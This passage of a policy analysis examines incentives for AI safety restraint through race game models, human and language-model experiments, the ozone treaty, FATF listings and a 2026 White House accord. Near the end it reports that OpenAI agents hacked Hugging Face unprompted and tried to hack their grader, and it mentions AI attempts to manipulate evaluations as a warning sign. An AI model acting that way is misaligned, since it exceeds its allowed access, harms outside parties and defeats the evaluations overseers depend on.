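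Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft. This advice is sensible if delaying a useful product is about as bad as permitting a dangerous one. It is less convincing for AI systems that could irreversibly harm people outside the industry, a harm the model leaves out.

### Giving private regulators a reason to look

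Penalties by rivals also depend on rivals noticing what a company does. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a *regulatory market* for this monitoring, in which a government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire a licensed private regulator to check that they meet them. Competition between regulators should produce better methods of inspection. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) extended the race model in *Both Eyes Open* to ask whether regulators would make the effort.

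Being thorough costs a regulator 1 unit more than being lax. In the main example, a thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and slows it to half the safe speed, while a lax one catches nobody. The government has to base its payments on results because, unlike the companies, it can't see which kind of regulator is in place.

One option is a *bounty* for each unsafe company a regulator catches. The other is a *vigilant incentive*, which pays every regulator but takes the money back if the government finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn the following:

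| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Under a bounty scheme, a regulator that deters all unsafe behaviour never collects a bounty. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator keeps its payment when companies behave well, so deterrence is profitable.

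The scheme has weaknesses even in the model. If companies become safe regardless of who inspects them, lax regulators earn more than thorough ones, and regulators become complacent. If every company is already unsafe, a thorough regulator loses money because it keeps its payment only if it catches both competitors, which happens 36% of the time. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to make thoroughness worthwhile then. But Bova and colleagues warn that such payments would also fund strict regulation where the risk is low. For the same reason, they find that a detection rate of about 60% serves the companies' collective interest better than a higher one.

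Vigilant incentives also require a government that can discover what its regulators missed, so the government still needs its own expertise. It must also be able to force companies to hire a regulator. It could force foreign companies to do so only by making this a condition of selling in its market.

### A two-player race in numbers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the race into a game for human participants. Its numbers make it possible to work out how large a penalty would have to be. In each round, a player earns:

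| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

An unsafe move earns 1.4 more than a safe one, whatever the rival does. An expected penalty above 1.4 per round would therefore make safe play the better choice if nothing else were at stake. With the detection rate of 0.3 and error rate of 0.1 from the ten-developer example, the fine would have to exceed 1.4/(0.3 − 0.1) = 7.

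A safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players get 50 each. A winner or tied player may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the share of moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faces no risk of a setback and keeps its round earnings.

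The table below gives a player's expected total. In the last column, the player makes one unsafe move and then plays safe, while the rival always plays safe.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Always safe against always unsafe | One unsafe move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 109.0 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 101.8 |
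| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 97.5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the players do slightly better if both are unsafe, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, they do much better if both are safe. If they could choose only between always safe and always unsafe, two safe players would both want to stay safe. Two unsafe players would also stay unsafe, because a player who switched to safety alone would get just 5.4.

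The last column shows a more tempting way to cheat, which is to make a single unsafe move. This puts a player half a step ahead for the rest of the game, enough to win the whole prize at little risk. The expected penalty needed to deter it is about 43 when the maximum risk is 60%, and about 38 when it is 90%. Both are roughly 30 times the 1.4 that an unsafe move earns in its own round. A fine based on what a company saved by skipping a test could therefore be far too small.

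Taking away the prize would be more effective. If a player who was caught lost everything, a detection rate of 42% would be enough to deter a single unsafe move at a maximum risk of 60%, and 39% at a maximum risk of 90%. The real-world equivalent would be barring a company from selling a model it had developed in breach of the rules.

### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online through Prolific. Some failed a comprehension test and many more ran out of time, which left 338 in the main analysis. Of these, 44% were from South Africa and 11% from Poland. They played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. After every round, they saw both players' moves, earnings, risk and progress. The prize of 100 was worth £2.

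Before collecting data, the researchers registered the prediction that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. They added the 10% treatment after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe moves from round 2 onwards |
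|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Neither prediction held. Unsafe play differed by only 0.03 standard deviations between the 60% and 90% treatments. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe. Unsafe play was more common at 10% than in the other two treatments, by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, both barely statistically significant.

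The clearest of the other explanations the researchers looked at was the rival's last move. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played unsafe (*p* = 0.002). Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later, though this link was weaker.

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead, which they attribute to fear of falling behind. After a round in which both players had chosen safe moves, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048). This result is fragile because it lost statistical significance when the analysis left out players' first moves, and the estimate was in the opposite direction among players who had just played unsafe. It also came from an exploratory analysis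 and needs to be confirmed by a new experiment. The evidence that people respond to a rival's unsafe move is considerably stronger, although it is also correlational.

These results suggest that a penalty may deter less than its expected loss implies. In a simplified evolutionary model of the game, when players strongly imitated successful ones, unsafe play was almost universal at 60% and almost absent at 90%. Real players hardly reacted to the same change. A possible setback at the end of the game may have felt remote to them. If so, a smaller penalty straight after each unsafe move could work better, but the experiment did not test this. Unsafe play also endangered only the player who chose it, so the experiment is little evidence of how people act when their recklessness could harm others.

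If unsafe moves do provoke more unsafe moves, early enforcement has an extra benefit, because stopping one violation may also prevent the rival's response. Reassurance could help too, since a company that can see its rival still running safety tests has less reason to abandon its own.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, the people in the original experiment had made unsafe moves 56% of the time. Among the seven models in the main comparison, the rate ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

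GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average with 54%, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of human choices. People also varied much more than most of the models did. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, the human games included all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs and instructions changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of more competition.

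Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model that it represented a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make decisions in a real race, the wording of an agent's instructions could therefore matter more than the penalties it faces, so an inspector would want to see those instructions.

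It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22%. The test did not cover the seven models in the main comparison, so their unsafe rates may partly come from misreading the game. For now, such simulations are a poor substitute for human participants in testing an incentive scheme.

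### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the games described so far, a reckless player endangers only itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study a disaster that ends both firms' profits. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's chief executive had called for companies to pace AI development, and they ask whether profit-seeking firms would do so without a government forcing them to.

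Two firms each continuously choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total past progress. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can occur at any moment, at a rate that may increase with the firm's distance above the threshold.

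Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms profit if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and each firm can see how capable the other is.

Fudenberg and Koh compare *racing*, in which both firms always go at full speed, with *pacing*. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance at speed *g*, just fast enough to keep up with the threshold. A firm that is ahead may wait while the other catches up.

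The simplest case is a constant disaster rate *λ* anywhere above the threshold. For two firms that start level at the threshold, racing together instead of pacing together raises profit growth by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *λ* is smaller than this, the extra growth is worth the danger and pacing breaks down. If the rival will race whatever happens, a firm that holds back to the threshold while in front avoids the danger for a time but gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. Racing therefore remains the best reply until *λ* exceeds that larger amount. Between the two cutoffs, racing together and pacing together are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone.

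The table gives an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Payoffs are relative to a firm's initial profit.

| Disaster rate *λ* | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Which patterns are equilibria | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Both | 0.09 |
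| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.400 | Both | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Both | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing | Any length |

In the three middle rows, the firms need no fines to keep pacing, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too, and both will be worse off. But they may not start pacing, because racing is also self-sustaining. A public agreement could help just by assuring each firm that the other intends to slow down. In the top row, an agreement without penalties would fail because each firm gains by breaking it.

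The last column covers firms that hide their newest systems. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only when it deploys a system after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can race unseen during the delay and keep its lead after its rival responds. At a disaster rate of 0.75, pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than about a quarter of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, which is the table's unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with lasting access, to shorten the delay. The benefit would be greatest at the lower disaster rates in the middle rows, where even brief secrecy destroys cooperation.

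Pacing is also easier to begin early. If both firms are already well above the threshold, they face a long and dangerous pause before safety catches up, so they may prefer to keep racing. With a disaster rate of 0.75, firms that are level with each other would pause only if they were less than about 0.04 units above the threshold. Two racing firms would pass that point in less than a tenth of a unit of time.

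Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A disaster rate of 0.4, which made pacing impossible at the lower *g*, then rules out permanent racing. The effect is weaker if the danger builds up gradually from zero, and racing can then remain an equilibrium however fast safety research advances. The model takes the speed of safety research as given, so it does not address who would pay to raise *g*.

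### More firms, rival states and imperfect information

Adding competitors makes unsafe moves more tempting. In Pham and colleagues' multiplayer version of the game, the prize stays at 100 however many compete. Two players who are always safe get 50 each from it, and five get 20 each. With five players and a maximum risk of 90%, a player who makes one unsafe move while everyone else stays safe can expect about 88, compared with 18 for staying safe. The expected penalty needed to deter that move is therefore about 69, up from 38 with two players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Any scheme for AI safety would then need stronger penalties as more companies reached the frontier, while monitoring them all would become harder.

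States may value winning differently from companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. The gain from racing depends on how well a head start predicts the winner. If two equally advanced countries both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. By the model's formula, racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance to 82% when the technology is fairly predictable (an uncertainty setting of 0.1), but only to 54% when it is much less predictable (a setting of 1). Racing is also less attractive when the winner's advantage is small, because a country that expects to live comfortably in second place has little reason to accept extra danger for a slightly better chance of coming first.

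This suggests that making losing less harmful would also discourage racing. Sharing the benefits of advanced AI, or guaranteeing that the winner will not use it against the loser, would reduce the temptation to race without requiring inspections, though such a guarantee is hard to believe from a military rival. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) add in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that race models tend to neglect social context, and that AI development need not become an arms race if institutions favour cooperation.

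Hidden actions are a bigger problem than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies, because in the model they are always revealed accurately after a fixed delay. Real inspectors might never find a secret project, or might accuse a firm that had kept its promise. False accusations are especially damaging if firms sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any violation. Suppose inspectors check both firms in each round and wrongly accuse each one 10% of the time. At least one false accusation will occur in 19% of rounds, so cooperation will last about five rounds on average even if nobody cheats. Cooperation would survive mistakes better under a milder response, such as a short period of faster development followed by a return to pacing, but this would also deter less cheating.

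Finally, every player in these models knows how large the danger is. Real companies disagree about it, and the least worried one can decide the outcome. Using the figures in the last table, a firm that believes the disaster rate is 0.4 expects to gain by racing, even if its rival believes the rate is 1.2 and would much rather pace. Such disagreement could undermine cooperation just as an uncertain threshold did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Research that measures the danger is therefore itself a safety contribution, but it will support restraint only if it persuades the least worried company.

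## The Montreal Protocol and financial-crime lists: making it costly to stay out

A government or company that thinks AI is fairly safe needs another reason to show restraint. Two international regimes have given reluctant governments such a reason on other issues. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade bans and payments to end the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

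### Trade bans and payments in the ozone treaty

The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, break down the ozone layer wherever in the world they escape. The Montreal Protocol required its signatories to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed it at first.

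The protocol treated outsiders more harshly. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to ban imports of listed products that contained CFCs, discourage exports of technology for making CFCs, and give no new subsidies for exporting equipment to make them. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

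A non-member could escape these trade bans by meeting the treaty's limits and supplying data to prove it, so the penalty depended more on behaviour than on membership. A country that rejected a later amendment counted as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment covered. The trade penalty therefore extended to the new rules each time members tightened the treaty.

The ten-developer example shows how such bans affect the decision to join. With a fine of 30, each member of a scheme with *k* members expects 4*k* − 13, while an outsider gets 4*k*. Suppose every member also refuses trade worth 2 to each outsider. An outsider then gets 2*k*, and by joining it would get 4(*k* + 1) − 13, which is 4*k* − 9. Joining is therefore better only if at least five others are members. Once nine have joined, the last outsider gets 18 if it stays out and 27 if it joins. Barrett describes this kind of tipping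 point in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The protocol guarded against starting too small by taking effect only after countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

Trade bans alone would have been a poor offer to China and India, which used few CFCs per person but expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. The treaty gave developing countries with low CFC consumption ten extra years to meet its limits. In 1990 members added the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, such as refitting a factory. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid more than $4 billion and agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Rich and poor countries each have seven seats on the committee that spends the money, and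 neither group can outvote the other.

The treaty's rules are milder for members that fall behind than for countries that stay out. Each member reports its production and trade every year. If the figures show a breach, or a member admits it will miss a target, a committee of ten members looks into the reasons and usually recommends a timetable and help in meeting it. Members can then issue a caution, and after that suspend the country's privileges under the treaty, including its right to trade. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports, donors paid to close its CFC factories, and production stopped in 2000.

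Self-reporting is easy to abuse, but atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Monitoring stations had exposed the cheating without factory inspections, but it took several years.

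The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. They have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

### Whether the penalties did the work

Many of the original members would have cut CFCs without any threat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites American government estimates from the 1980s that the controls would cost the United States $21 billion. The estimated benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, were about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone, and $3.6 trillion if others joined. The United States therefore fits Barrett's case of a country that gains enough to pay for the cuts by itself. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued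 in 1997 that the early cuts looked voluntary, since many countries had already gone well beyond what the treaty required.

Producers had their own reasons to support limits. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and was developing substitutes that it could sell at a higher price. It publicly backed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A global phase-out would create a market for the substitutes and keep cheaper CFCs from undercutting them.

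This explanation fits the United States and the early cuts well, but it is weaker for countries that had no substitutes to sell and much less to gain. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992 as the ban on products approached, and writers on the treaty often cite it as an example of trade pressure working. The timing of China's and India's decisions to join suggests that payments mattered too. The substitutes were also partly a result of the treaty, because companies had more reason to invest in them once governments had promised to remove the competing products. It seems that self-interest got the treaty started and that penalties and payments made it universal. Nobody can test this directly, because almost every country joined before the bans had been in force long enough to do much economic harm.

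### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses a model to test whether a trade penalty could achieve the same for climate change, where self-interest is much weaker. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does damage worth *γ* worldwide. A country that makes up a share *θ* of the world economy suffers *θγ* of that damage, so on its own it would choose a carbon price of *θγ*. The average price across the world is *γ* times the sum of every country's *θ*². Ten equal countries would reach 10% of the right price, *γ*. With the actual sizes of the world's economies, the figure is about 12%. Treaties without penalties hardly improve on this, because in the simple model the only stable groups have two or three members.

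Nordhaus proposes a club whose members all adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. A tariff based on the carbon content of each product would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a tariff would barely affect its coal plants.

The table shows his example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Figures are in billions of dollars a year.

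| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff changes the answer because the United States would lose $15.6 billion in trade as an outsider, but as a member would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries still outside. A small tariff pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive, so members profit from carrying out the threat. That makes the threat unusually credible, since most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

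Nordhaus then let 15 regions choose, with tariffs from 0% to 10% and four carbon prices.

| Carbon price per tonne | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| Any, with no tariff | No region joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins at a tariff of 2% or more |
| $50 | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains at 5% or more |
| $100 | Most regions stay out, and even 10% does not bring in everyone |

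The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the cost of staying out. In the simple version of the model, quadrupling both the damage and the carbon price multiplies the net cost of joining by 16. For the United States, that cost would rise from $8.2 billion to about $131 billion, while the trade effect of a 4% tariff would still be worth only about $52 billion. A penalty large enough to enforce modest rules can therefore be too small to enforce strict ones.

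These results also assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to permit the club's tariff and prohibit retaliation, but outsiders would have to accept the amendment. If retaliation wiped out the $36.7 billion gain in the American example, joining would still be better by $7.4 billion. A full trade war could easily cost more than that. Nordhaus warns of serious danger to the trading system and says governments should not use this method for every worthy cause.

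Nordhaus is also wary of payments between members. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and then someone can propose another split. Yet the ozone treaty paid its poorer members for decades without collapsing. One reason may be that donors' shares follow a scale the United Nations already uses, and the fund covers only the extra cost of complying, so there is less to bargain over. Nordhaus would instead exempt poor countries until their incomes rise.

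### How FATF turns a list into a penalty

The G7 countries created FATF in 1989 without a treaty, and it cannot levy tariffs. It now has about 40 members, but its standards reach more than 200 jurisdictions through a wider network, according to FATF (2026). In a *mutual evaluation*, experts from other countries rate each jurisdiction's laws and how well they work in practice.

According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country came under review in the previous round of evaluations if, for example, it fell short on 20 or more of the 40 ratings for its laws, or if its system had low effectiveness on six or more of 11 outcomes. Refusing to take part or blocking publication of the results was also a ground for review, so a country could not avoid review by declining to be evaluated. A country under review then had a year to improve before FATF considered naming it publicly.

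A country that makes too little progress agrees on an action plan with FATF and goes on the *grey list* (officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring"). To get off, it has to complete nearly all of the plan and pass an inspection visit. FATF's members then decide by consensus whether to remove it, according to *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025), a guide from Uganda's anti-money-laundering agency, the Financial Intelligence Authority. The *black list* is for the most serious cases. FATF asks governments to apply extra checks to business with these countries, and in the worst cases to take countermeasures. The sequence resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, with a private warning first and a heavy penalty only at the end.

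The grey list carries no such request for sanctions, but banks and investors penalize listed countries for their own reasons, to avoid risk. A bank that handles dirty money can face enormous fines, as HSBC did in 2012 when it paid American authorities $1.9 billion. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how a listing can set off automatic procedures at the large banks that process international payments. These banks may ask for more documents, cut credit lines or end their dealings with local banks. If a small country brings in less revenue than the extra checks cost, a bank saves money by leaving. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this *market enforcement*. It avoids the second-order free-rider problem because each bank punishes the country to protect itself, and no government has to pay for the sanction.

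By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112. Of these, 85 had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) shows 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off it in October.

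The black list has been less successful, and still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Myanmar was on the grey list in 2021 and has since moved to the black list, so a heavier penalty does not always work after a lighter one has failed. A government already cut off from most of the world's banks has little more to lose from being listed.

### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate of the grey list's effect comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries are hard to compare with the rest because weak institutions could both put a country on the list and drive investors away. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, including interest rates, credit ratings and world growth. They used lasso, a machine-learning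 method, to pick those that best predicted either capital inflows or a listing, then estimated the effect of listing with these held constant.

Listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%), or about 1.9% of a year's output for each quarter the loss lasts. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank lending each fell by around 3% of quarterly GDP or more. Some of the money may have moved into informal channels, but the researchers judged most of the decline to be real.

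The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Listings made up only 0.7% of the observations, and the estimate ranged from 4.8% to 8.2% depending on how many quarters around the announcement the researchers counted. Several earlier studies had found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui separated the effect of publication from adjustments investors had already made, and found a smaller drop of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Even a drop of that size gives a government short of foreign currency a strong reason to pass a law.

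They also found that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This matters for the design of any penalty. In the ten-developer example, a wrongly accused member pays a fine once, but a country that FATF listed by mistake could keep suffering losses long after FATF had corrected the mistake.

### Paper compliance, poor countries and unequal voice

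A country leaves the list by completing an action plan, whether or not money laundering has fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui state explicitly that their results measure pressure on governments and do not show that the pressure reduces crime. They cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which they bear economic costs for reforms that change little. Partly to address this problem, FATF began rating effectiveness as well as laws, and its current round of evaluations gives effectiveness more weight. But effectiveness is harder to judge than whether a law exists, so disputes over ratings are likely to grow.

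Listing also hurts people who had no part in the failure. An honest importer loses its credit line along with everyone else, and a migrant may find it harder to send money home. Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and they cite evidence that listed countries also receive less aid and multilateral lending. In October 2024 FATF responded by giving the least developed countries more time and sparing them priority review unless they pose a significant risk. That should help, although it means accepting weaker controls in some countries.

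Most of the countries that FATF judges have no vote in it. Membership does not fully protect a country, since Turkey and South Africa were both members when FATF put them on its grey list. Still, a group that began with the world's richest countries writes the standards and decides who has met them. The ozone treaty's fund gives poorer members half the votes, which is probably one reason they accepted its conditions with less resentment.

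### Which features AI shares

A few developers build frontier AI, much as a handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. They also depend on advanced chips, which cross borders and which governments can withhold. A club of the countries that design, make and buy these chips could put an outsider at a real disadvantage.

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues drew on FATF directly in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an international organisation that would certify whole countries, instead of individual companies, for how well they oversee AI. The organisation would then not have to inspect thousands of companies. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them, and could also withhold inputs such as specialised chips. The import ban is doubtful because it resembles the ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing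 them, which the ozone treaty's members gave up as unworkable. A customs officer can't tell whether a model from an uncertified country helped to design a car. Blocking a foreign company's AI service is easier because the model is itself the product.

The largest difference is in measurement. Ozone negotiators could rate each chemical by how much damage a tonne of it does relative to CFC-11, add up a country's total, and limit it. Danger from AI has no comparable unit. FATF shows that a regime can function without one by relying on expert ratings, though this leads to the paper compliance its critics describe. AI also has nothing like the monitoring stations that detected illegal CFC-11, because a dangerous training run leaves no trace in the air.

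In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former chair of FATF's Risk Group, suggests agreeing on warning signs instead. These include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual increases in computing power. Countries would decide beforehand which kinds of development to slow or pause when these signs appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and have serious enough consequences, to make compliance the sensible choice. This goal is reasonable, but it depends on the signs being specific. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, a vague warning of an approaching threshold had little effect on what players gave.

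AI developers also have no cheap substitute for the dangerous product. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell its customers something else, but a developer that pauses has nothing to offer in place of the more capable model. A safety method that cost little and left performance intact would change this, and would probably do more to support an agreement than a larger penalty.

Self-interest got the ozone treaty started, but it is a weaker motive for restraint in AI, even if great powers might provide some safety for their own sake, as Blomquist and colleagues suggest. When the United States cut CFCs alone, it lost little and its rivals gained no military advantage. A country that acted alone to restrain its AI developers might lose a lot, and its rivals might gain a military advantage.

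Nordhaus's results suggest that a club for AI could start with modest demands. A long pause at the frontier would be hard to enforce, like his $100 carbon price, because the countries with the most to give up are also the ones best able to bear a penalty and retaliate. Incident reports and working shutdown mechanisms are much less burdensome, so a modest loss of market access might be enough to enforce them. The ozone treaty also began with weaker requirements. In 1987 its members agreed to halve CFCs, in 1990 to end their use, and in 1992 to do so by 1996 in rich countries. AI negotiators could copy this approach only if the danger grew slowly enough to leave time for the later rounds.

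## The 2026 White House accord: voluntary promises and outside auditors

AI companies have accepted modest demands before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They each promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in February 2025, stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

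The signatories of the Seoul commitments kept the easier promise, to publish their policies, better than the promise to stop. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed companies with published policies in February 2025, it named eight of the signatories, although xAI's policy was still a draft. Others published theirs later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause. The Seoul commitments included no penalty for abandoning the promise to stop.

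### What six companies signed

The next round of promises followed an accident earlier in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. He acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

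On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an agreement that goes by two names. Anthropic calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump told government agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies made four commitments:

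- to adopt internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models;
- to give internal safety staff enough authority to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words that The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes;
- to work with independent auditors, who assess whether the systems behave as their designers intended;
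- to have an independent committee of the board review reports on the controls.

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop their own models and rent computing power to other developers. No Chinese or European developer signed either. These companies appear to lose nothing by staying out, because the accord offers no benefits exclusive to members.

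Trump called the accord "morally binding". He explained that the companies had their own survival at stake and would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, and Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce them.

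Rivals are badly placed to police each other. Google, for example, cannot see whether OpenAI skipped a test. A company that accuses a rival could also gain that rival's customers, so outsiders have reason to discount the accusation. If several companies agreed to shut out a violator, they might break competition law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

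### Deadlines without penalties

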